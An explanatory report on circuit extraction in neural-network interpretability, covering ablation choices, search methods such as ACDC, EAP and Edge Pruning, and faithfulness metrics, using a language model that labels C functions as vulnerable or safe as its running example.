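# Circuit extraction: finding the part of a network that a detector uses

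## What is a circuit, and why might a detector use only part of its network?

Circuit extraction is a technique from interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use it to look for a small set of a network's parts that can still produce the network's answers when everything else is switched off. This report covers its use on detectors, which are networks trained or used to decide whether a given thing is present in their input, such as an object in a picture, machine-written prose in an essay, or a flaw in a piece of code.

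The running example is a case of the last kind. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2b label 472 C or C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. Half of the functions had a known security flaw. Gemma-2-2b is a general model from Google with about two billion weights, and it received no further training for the task. Most of what such a model has learned, such as how to continue a recipe, has no obvious bearing on whether a C function writes past the end of a buffer. This raises the question of how much of the network takes part in the answer.

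### A transformer as a graph

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this many times. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to that sum. In the simplest version, ReLU, this function turns every negative value into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which, unlike the weights, changes with the input.

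Gemma-2-2b is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, here a list of 2,304 numbers. A series of layers, 26 in this model, then updates these vectors in turn. Each layer has attention heads (eight here), which carry information from one token's position to another. For example, a head might carry the declared size of a buffer to the line that writes into it. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains thousands of neurons and processes each position separately.

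No layer overwrites the work of an earlier one. Each head and each MLP block computes a vector and adds it to a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. If x₀ is a token's starting vector and o₁, o₂ and so on are the vectors added along the way, then, some rescaling aside, the stream ends up as

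x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

From here on, "component" means either an attention head or a whole MLP block. Gemma-2-2b has 26 × 8 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so n is 234.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component contains a separate term from every component in earlier layers. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the units they have chosen to analyze, and the edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count 32,000 edges even in GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer language model from 2019.

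A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes or edges that roughly reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the network is ablated, or replaced by something uninformative. In practice, a task is a set of inputs and a way of measuring the output. For the code detector, the inputs would be the C functions, and the measure might be the gap between the model's scores for "vulnerable" and "safe". Because a circuit is defined for a particular task, changing the inputs or the measure may change the circuit.

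A circuit also depends on granularity, the size of the units used to describe it. The nodes can be whole components or, as Conmy and colleagues list, single neurons, the separate inputs of an attention head, or a separate copy of each unit for every token position. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that researchers still debate what counts as a component. A circuit that contains 5% of a model's heads could contain a very different share of its neurons.

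### The first circuits were detectors

The first circuits that researchers studied under that name were also detectors, though of simpler things than security flaws. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories and is not a transformer. Their nodes were features, meaning neurons or combinations of neurons, and a circuit was a set of these features together with the weights between them. In one early layer, they found neurons that fire on curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, counts ten of these neurons and notes that nobody had optimised them for curves, since training rewarded the network only for getting the categories right.

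The weights into a curve detector turned out to be interpretable. The detector takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights whose positive values lie along the shape of the curve. Cruder detectors of the opposite orientation connect through negative weights, which inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used these principles to build a small network by hand, and its artificial curve neurons were close to the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism. The definition by ablation requires much less, because a set of parts can satisfy it even if nobody knows what any of them does.

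### Switching a part off

Ablating a part means replacing its output, so we have to choose what to replace it with. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual choices. The examples below imagine a head in the code detector that responds when a function checks a string's length before copying it.

| Ablation | What replaces the part's output | Example |
|---|---|---|
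| Zero | Zero | The head adds nothing to the stream, for any function |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | The head adds the same middling signal for every function |
| Resample | Its value on another input | For a function with no check, the head adds what it added for a function that has one |

For resample ablation, researchers often pair a clean input that triggers the behaviour with a corrupted input, a minimally changed version that does not. For example, the clean input might be a function that copies a string unchecked, and the corrupted input might be the same function with the check added.

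The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can change which components look important. Suppose a head adds the same constant to the residual stream whatever the input. The constant carries no information, but the later layers learned with it always present. Zero ablation removes it, so the model gets worse and the head looks important, whereas mean ablation leaves the constant in place. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats this example, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needed more components to maintain its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the method used to ablate the rest of the network.

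Li and Janson separate two effects that ablating part of a network can have. It deletes the information that the part carried about the input, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To see how much of the damage came from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. They tested GPT-2 Small on a language task rather than a detection task; the model has to supply the right name at the end of a sentence. For the median component, the least harmful constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the replacement used.

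Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation because, they argue, zeros and averages push a network into states that no real input produces. But on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their search algorithm did poorly with resampled values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

### Reasons to expect a small circuit

One reason is the mismatch between a general model and a narrow job. Early evidence pointed this way. Michel and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts, zeroed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time, on several tasks, and found that most of them contributed very little. (One at a time is a weak test. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing.)

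The other reason comes from pruning, the practice of deleting weights from a trained network so that it needs less computing power to run. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) note that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without reducing its accuracy. Their hypothesis about training, which people often cite loosely, is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, if trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy after at most as many training steps.

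More formally, suppose the full network starts from weights θ₀ and reaches its lowest validation loss at step j, with test accuracy a. Then there is a mask m, a list with a 1 or a 0 for each weight, that keeps far fewer weights than the full network has. If the network instead starts from m ⊙ θ₀ (the starting weights, with those where m is 0 set to zero) and trains with m held fixed, it reaches its lowest validation loss at some step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a.

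To find such a "winning ticket", Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained again, usually over several rounds. On small image classifiers, the tickets were 10–20% of the original network's size or less. One digit classifier performed as well as the full network with 3.6% of its weights. When they gave a ticket new random starting values, it did far worse.

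All of these subnetworks are retrained after pruning, but a circuit has to work with the weights it already has. Retraining can make a large difference. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed about 35% of the MLP neurons from a seven-billion-parameter model for writing code. Its score on a programming test fell from 85% to 43%, and some further training raised it to 68%. The lottery ticket result therefore makes it plausible that a small network could do a detector's job, but does not show that a given trained detector does the job with a small part of its network.

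### Reasons to doubt it

Parts of a network often have more than one role. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no feature that these share. They call such neurons polysemantic. They also found that one layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. A car circuit extracted from this network would therefore have to include a good part of what the network uses to detect dogs.

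The problem may be using neurons as the unit of analysis. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. These are small extra networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of many more directions than the layer has neurons. Some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret turned out to carry interpretable features. If this holds generally, a circuit that is small when described in those directions might look large and messy when described in neurons.

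A circuit can also include parts of the network that every task needs. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter language model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to 20 orders of magnitude. After masking, comparable models failed every benchmark in the test. Such neurons would have to be in the circuit for every task, including detecting vulnerable code, so a part can be vital to that task without being specific to it.

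Siam and colleagues found the converse problem in their pruning experiments. They scored each MLP neuron by how much more active it was on the target task (mathematics or code) than on chat and general questions. Removing the 10% with the highest scores made the models collapse, which is consistent with a small specialised core. But removing the lowest-scoring neurons also hurt performance. In the smaller code model, with 1.5 billion parameters, removing about the bottom 5% lowered the model's score from 63% to 48%. The neurons that looked least relevant to code were evidently still contributing to it, though these models generate text, and a yes-or-no detector may tolerate more pruning.

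### Three meanings of "unused"

If someone deletes 80% of the neurons in the code detector and its labels stay the same, those neurons may or may not have been unused, depending on what "unused" means.

A part is *never used* if there is no input on which it matters, which is very hard to establish. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. The paper leaves open whether these neurons are dead or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in that text. This uncertainty matters for a detector because a neuron that responds to an unusual type of flaw will look dead on any test set that lacks the flaw.

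A part is *unused for this task* if replacing it doesn't change the detector's answers on any of the task's inputs, even if the part matters on other inputs. For example, a neuron that helps only with French verbs would be unused in the code detector. Circuit extraction needs this sense of "unused", but a judgment that a part is unused is only as reliable as the inputs chosen to represent the task and the ablation used to test the part.

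A part is *unused on this input* if it plays no role in the answer to one particular example. The usual evidence is that the part is inactive, meaning its activation is zero or close to zero, which is common. *BitSparse* (2026) measured that about 93% of the MLP activations are zero on average in Nemotron-H, an eight-billion-parameter model whose activation function produces exact zeros. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that most current models have many values close to zero but no exact zeros. In those models, someone has to choose a cut-off for counting a part as inactive.

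*Sharing Matters* (2024) found that neurons inactive on one example of a task become active on others, and that few are inactive on every example, so the 93% is not spare capacity. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the curve detector that *Curve Detectors* examines most closely fires in just 11% of cases, because most patches of most photographs contain no suitable curve.

A component can matter for an input even when it outputs almost nothing on that input. For example, the imagined head that responds to length checks adds almost nothing on a function with no check, so zero ablation would change almost nothing. But the model might label that function vulnerable because the signal is missing. Resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a function that has a check, could then flip the label.

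Part of a network can also be active without being relevant to a particular output. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) traced individual next-word predictions through twelve language models and found that each prediction drew on 1–3% of the model. The rest of the model was still active. About three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear transformation of the layer's input, which the layer applies regardless of the word the model is about to produce.

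## How is a circuit extracted from a trained network?

Activations alone do not show which parts of a network matter, so researchers have to ablate parts and see whether the output changes. Conmy and colleagues set out the workflow that earlier studies had followed by hand. Researchers choose a behaviour, inputs and a measure that capture it, and how finely to divide the network into parts. They then ablate parts one by one until they can remove no more without losing the behaviour. They often repeat the process with slightly different inputs. Researchers have since automated the search, but people still make the other choices, which limit what a search can find.

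### Setting up the search

The behaviour must be narrow enough to measure with one number. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used six such tasks on GPT-2 Small, all of which involve completing text rather than detecting anything. In one, the model reads that a war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17-something and must supply the last two digits. The measure is the total probability of 42 through 99 minus the total probability of 00 through 41. The corrupted input is the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, which removes the reason to prefer a late end year.

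For the code detector, a clean input might copy 64 bytes into a 16-byte buffer, and the corrupted version might copy them into a 64-byte buffer. Changing a number is more convenient than adding a safety check because resample ablation usually swaps activations position by position, and an extra line of code would shift the position of everything after it.

To run a circuit inside its model, researchers give every edge a switch. Let z be what node u outputs in the current run, and z′ what it outputs when the full model reads the corrupted input. The switch i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The input to node v is then the sum, over all edges into v, of

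i · z + (1 − i) · z′

The network gives its ordinary output for the clean input when every switch is on, and the output it would give for the corrupted input when every switch is off. The aim is to find a setting with few switches on that still gives roughly the clean output. Even GPT-2 Small has more than 2 to the power of 32,000 possible settings, far too many to test one by one.

A made-up detector shows how the search methods get around this. Its score for "vulnerable" is the sum of four parts:

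| Part | Clean input | Corrupted input | Change in score if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| b | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| d | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Part a might respond to a copy too long for its buffer, and part b to any copy. Part c might be a weak clue, and part d a constant that shifts the result towards "safe".

### Greedy removal

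Conmy and colleagues published the Automatic Circuit Discovery algorithm (ACDC) in 2023. It starts with every edge switched on and works backwards from the output. At each node, it switches off the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the value each carries with the corrupted value, and reruns the model after each change. If the output gets worse by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays off for the rest of the search. Otherwise, the algorithm switches it back on.

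Suppose the threshold for the toy detector is a change of 0.5 in the score. Swapping part a lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.0, so we keep it. Swapping c lowers the score by only 0.2, and swapping b or d doesn't change it, so we remove all three. The circuit is part a alone, which gives a score of 3.8 when the other parts are at their corrupted values.

The circuit leaves out b because b has the same value on both inputs, so swapping one value for the other has no effect. Zero ablation at the same threshold would have kept b, since it supplies a quarter of the clean score.

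Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In one task, the model had to work out whether a variable held a set or a string. Both inputs in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation instead and found that it gives more complete circuits.

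On real language models, ACDC usually measures the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the full model's probability for an answer y, and Q(y) is the circuit's, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's is zero when the two agree on every answer and grows as they move apart. ACDC drops an edge if doing so raises the divergence by less than the threshold. Because it compares each step with the current circuit rather than with the full model, small increases can add up. With a threshold of 0.5, ACDC could drop ten edges that each add 0.4, raising the divergence by 4.0 in total. Conmy and colleagues also found that the order of testing changed the result in one of their tasks.

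On a version of the war task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well with components that push against the right answer, such as some of GPT-2 Small's heads in the task of supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. A search that maximises the right name's lead will discard these heads, because removing them increases that lead. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

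The main drawback of ACDC is that it needs a separate run of the model for each edge. The number of edges grows with roughly the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this by describing the number of runs as growing exponentially with the number of nodes. Large models still need many runs. For example, CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion weights, has 3.88 million edges.

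### Gradient estimates

Syed and colleagues avoid testing the edges one by one. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when some quantity inside the network moves slightly. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for every node at once. Multiplying a gradient by the distance an activation would move gives an estimate of what swapping it would do. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from u to v as

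(z′ − z) · ∇L(x)

where z and z′ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, L is a loss such as the task measure with its sign reversed, and ∇L(x) is the gradient of L with respect to v's input, taken on the clean input x. The outputs are vectors, so the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs, however many edges there are. Researchers then rank the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keep the top k.

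The estimate is exact for the toy detector because the score is a plain sum. Its gradient with respect to each part is 1, so the estimated changes equal the true ones: −3.0, 0, −0.2 and 0. If k is 1, EAP keeps only a.

The estimate goes wrong when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose the detector turns its score s into a probability with the usual S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The clean score of 4.0 gives a probability of 0.98, where the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of about 0.018. EAP therefore estimates that swapping a would lower the probability by 3.0 × 0.018, or about 0.05. The probability would actually fall to 0.73, a drop of 0.25. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the EAP score is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, regardless of how much the activation matters.

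Hanna and colleagues fixed this by taking the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Nobody can blend two sentences, but it is possible to blend the vectors that the model turns them into. If x and x′ now stand for those vectors, their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the edge as

(z′ − z) · (1/m) · Σ ∇L( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to m

This multiplies the same difference in activations by the average gradient over *m* steps along the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough. In the toy detector, if the score rises evenly from 0.8 to 4.0 along that line, the five gradients average about 0.072. The estimated drop for *a* is then about 0.22, much closer to the true 0.25.

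Plain EAP also cannot use KL divergence as its loss. On the clean input, the divergence compares the unablated model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because blended inputs produce outputs that differ from the clean one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as an advantage, since researchers often use the same divergence to evaluate the finished circuit.

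Neither EAP nor EAP-IG estimates the effects of individual edges very well. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between EAP's scores and the real effects of swapping each edge's value. Yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average over three tasks. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but it ranked the few dozen most important edges better. For choosing a circuit, that ranking matters more than accuracy on the thousands of edges that have almost no effect.

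In the experiments by Hanna and colleagues, the circuits from EAP-IG matched the full model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. The gap was widest where EAP failed, as on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, where its circuits did not work until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the model needed. But on the task of supplying a name, circuits chosen by real swaps recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%.

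### Learned masks

ACDC and EAP judge edges one at a time. A learned mask is a set of switches that researchers train together, with the network's own weights frozen. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used one to find out whether BERT encodes grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They attached switches to its weights, trained them along with a small classifier on top, and minimised

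task loss + λ · (expected share of switches that are on)

λ sets the penalty for keeping a part. One switch could control a single weight, a neuron, or a whole 768-by-768 weight matrix, so the method works at several levels of detail.

Training follows gradients, and a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues therefore let the switches take intermediate values during training, drawn at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. They kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training and then raised it gradually, so that the pressure to switch parts off came later.

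Their setup switched a weight off by setting it to zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuit discovery by dropping the classifier, training the switches to match the full model's output, and blending each activation with its corrupted value instead of zero.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) moved the switches from nodes to edges. They mixed clean and corrupted values by the same rule as above, but let each switch take any value from 0 to 1 during training. The loss was the KL divergence from the full model plus a term that pushed the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, they set switches above a cut-off such as 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

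Because each node now reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, the model can no longer keep a single running total in the residual stream. Edge Pruning has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory. Training also tended to stall with too many edges still on when only the edges had switches, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a switch for each node that turns off all of its outgoing edges at once.

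Gao and colleagues keep the switches strictly on or off. Each node has a trainable number between −1 and 1, and a step function turns the node on if the number is positive. During the backward pass, they replace the step with a smooth curve to give training a gradient. The loss is the task loss plus a small penalty for every node kept. Their nodes are single neurons and single channels of the attention heads and the residual stream, which are much finer units than whole heads and MLP blocks.

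Each of the 20 tasks that Gao and colleagues used is a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their models are not detectors, but these tasks are closer to a yes-or-no decision than most in this literature. At every level of accuracy they tried, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by gradient. However, the masks needed a lot of tuning, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task to find good settings. The resulting circuit often still contained a few nodes that they could remove by hand.

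On the toy detector, λ works much like ACDC's threshold. The loss is the distance from the clean score of 4.0 plus λ for each part kept. If λ is 0.5, keeping a alone gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and keeping both a and c gives 0 + 1.0 = 1.0, so the best circuit is a. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.3 and 0.2, so the best circuit includes both a and c. The three approaches agree here because the parts of a sum do not affect one another. In a real network they do, and an edge's value may depend on which other edges are on. Training the switches together can take account of this, though it can also find a circuit that works but that the model does not use.

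### Cost and results

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on one H100 graphics processor, using GPT-2 Small and the task of supplying a name. Each approach had to remove 96.6% of the edges. A lower divergence means a closer match to the full model.

| Method | What it optimises | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | No overall goal; limits the damage from each removal | 5 h 13 min | Too slow | 0.92 |
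| EAP | No overall goal; ranks edges by estimated separate effects | 21 s | 3 h 24 min | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | Match to the full model and share of edges removed, together | 46 min | 51 min | 0.25 |

Edge Pruning's times barely change as the dataset grows because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, while EAP takes longer because it has to process every example. EAP is by far the fastest with small datasets, but its circuit here was very poor. Choosing at random between the two names in the sentence would give a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC's circuit was also worse than random choice.

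The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, because the divergence is the quantity that method trains on. It also leaves out EAP-IG. The gap was much smaller on simpler tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The harder task is probably the better guide for a detector whose inputs vary as much as C functions do.

Researchers can also combine the methods. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remained, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using EAP as a first pass before Edge Pruning. Edge Pruning scales to CodeLlama-13B, but running it on that model took 32 H100 processors.

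All of these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by training an agent with reinforcement learning. The agent removes edges step by step and earns a reward when the remaining circuit still reproduces the behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent also found circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on, without a new search for each.

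Researchers should check a circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it, whichever extraction method they use. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier studies tested circuits on the same examples used to find them, which can hide overfitting. A stricter check applies the method to tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is known in advance. Edge Pruning recovered the circuit perfectly for both programs that Bhaskar and colleagues tried, one of which reverses a list. The correct circuit isn't known for a trained detector, so researchers usually compare against circuits traced by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that these probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

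### Cutting the circuit out

Finding a circuit does not make the model smaller. With resample ablation, the rest of the network still has to run on the corrupted input to supply the replacement values. With zero or mean ablation, researchers normally overwrite a component's output but leave the component in place, so the model often runs more slowly.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, wanted a smaller model that could do one task by itself. They report that deleting everything outside a known circuit has disastrous results. The toy detector shows one reason. Inside the model, circuit a gives 3.8 on the clean input, but 0.8 comes from the corrupted values of b, c and d. Deleting those three parts lowers the score to 3.0.

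Mean ablation avoids this problem because an average is a constant that can be stored. In the toy detector, the averages of b, c and d over the two inputs are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.5, which add up to 0.9. A standalone detector that computes a + 0.9 would score 3.9 on the clean input and 0.9 on the corrupted one, without computing b, c or d.

García-Carrasco and colleagues did the same with GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm resembles ACDC but tests whole components, because removing them saves more time on current hardware than removing scattered edges. It starts at the last layer, replaces one head or MLP block at a time with its average output, and measures how much the KL divergence from the original model rises. If the rise is below a threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the component and adds its average output to the residual stream as a constant. The search needed only 150 to 250 examples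 per task, and the remaining weights got no further training.

The three tasks tested were completing a three-letter acronym, supplying the right name, and giving a valid end year for a war. The figures below are averages over five runs. The share of parameters (mainly weights) excludes the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

| Task | Accuracy, only heads removed | Parameters removed | Accuracy, heads and MLP blocks removed | Parameters removed |
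|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | 99.92% | 32.88% | 78.64% | 63.70% |
| Name | 100% | 28.66% | 96.53% | 72.31% |
| End year | 100% | 32.65% | 99.84% | 82.77% |

Removing heads alone cannot eliminate more than about a third of the parameters, because each MLP block in GPT-2 Small has as many weights as 24 heads. On the acronym task, one extracted model got every answer right with just two of the 144 heads, but it kept all twelve MLP blocks. Shrinking the model further requires removing MLP weights, and how many can be removed varies considerably by task. With zero ablation, the acronym model could shrink by only about 20% before its accuracy collapsed.

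The largest reduction, 82.77%, was on the end-year task, which may be the easiest of the three because many end years count as correct. For comparison, García-Carrasco and colleagues trained new models of similar size to imitate GPT-2 Small on the same few examples. These models reached 93% on the end-year task, but only about 11% on acronyms and 2% on names. Extraction therefore had the greatest advantage over training a new model on acronyms and names, which a small model could not learn from so little data.

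These tasks also have short inputs of a fixed length. A vulnerability detector gives an equally short answer, but its input functions differ in length, structure and type of flaw. An average over these inputs may poorly represent what a component does on any one of them, so a detector might not shrink as much.

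## How is a circuit scored against the full model?

To score a circuit, researchers run it with the rest of the model ablated and compare its output with the full model's. A faithfulness score measures how close the two outputs are. Researchers use several such scores, which can give conflicting results for the same circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual criteria come from the task of supplying the right name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that produces the answer "Mary". Their measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference over many sentences, and F(C) the circuit's average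 when all other heads are mean-ablated. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The full model averaged 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. C₁ alone would be perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit,

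|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through C₂. The large difference exposes the omission.

Minimality means that the circuit has no needless parts. For each node v, there should be some set K of other nodes in the circuit for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

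is large. The definition needs K because of duplicates. In a circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a node from C₁ changes nothing until C₂ is gone.

Every head in the name circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, groups of heads with the same function, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the difference between the circuit and the model. The differences were small for the random subsets and the groups, but the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score.

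They also tested a simpler circuit that left out several of the heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it looked better than the larger circuit. But removing random subsets showed that it was less complete.

### A common scale

A gap of 0.46 means little without knowing how badly the model does when nothing is left of it. Researchers now often use a normalised score. If m is the task measure and ∅ is the model with everything ablated, the score is

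f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

The toy detector from the previous section scores 4.0 on the clean input and 0.8 on the corrupted one. Its circuit is part a alone, which contributes 3.0 on the clean input. For the table, we turn scores into probabilities with the S-shaped function from that section and assume that the detector answers "vulnerable" when its score is above 2.

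| | Resample ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit a's score on the clean input | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Fully ablated score | 0.8 | 0 |
| Normalised score of a | (3.8 − 0.8) / (4.0 − 0.8) = 0.94 | 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 |
| Normalised score of a and b | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence of a from the full detector | 0.0004 | 0.012 |
| Same answer as the full detector? | Yes | Yes |

Part b again looks useless under resample ablation and useful under zero ablation. It belongs in the circuit if we want to explain the whole clean score, but not if we only want to explain the difference between the two inputs.

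The normalised score can also go above 1. Under zero ablation, the circuit of a, b and c scores 4.5, or 1.13 after normalising. This is because it lacks part d, which pulls the full detector towards "safe". When researchers average scores over many inputs, a score above 1 on one input can hide a score below 1 on another.

KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it compares the two sets of probabilities input by input and is never negative. But it has no upper limit, which makes a single value hard to interpret. For a language model used as a detector, it may also cover every token the model could produce, most of which are unrelated to the verdict.

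The simplest alternative is agreement, the share of inputs on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including when the model is wrong. This is close to what the user of a detector cares about, but it ignores how confident the answers are and can give a useless circuit a high score. If a detector flags 5% of functions, a circuit that labels every function safe will agree with it 95% of the time.

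### How the test changes the score

Real circuits are as sensitive to these choices as the toy one. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also rescored the name circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially, and the median was well over 100%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position than when they ablated only at positions outside the circuit. Across the combinations, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

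The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first, then dividing the circuit's mean by the model's, gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower score for their circuit. Scores on single sentences also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

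uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuits fail worst. They paired 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination and measured the KL divergence for each of the million pairs. The name circuit had a mean of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. In the worst case, Sean gives a basketball to someone and the full model answers "Tiffany", while the circuit answers "them". Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts outside the circuit matter in romantic contexts.

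These pairs were a deliberately hard test, because the corrupted sentence could have a different object and place as well as different names. With the original, more closely matched pairs, the mean fell to 0.59, but the worst cases were still more than 15 standard deviations above it. The circuit for the end-year task did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even on its ten worst pairs.

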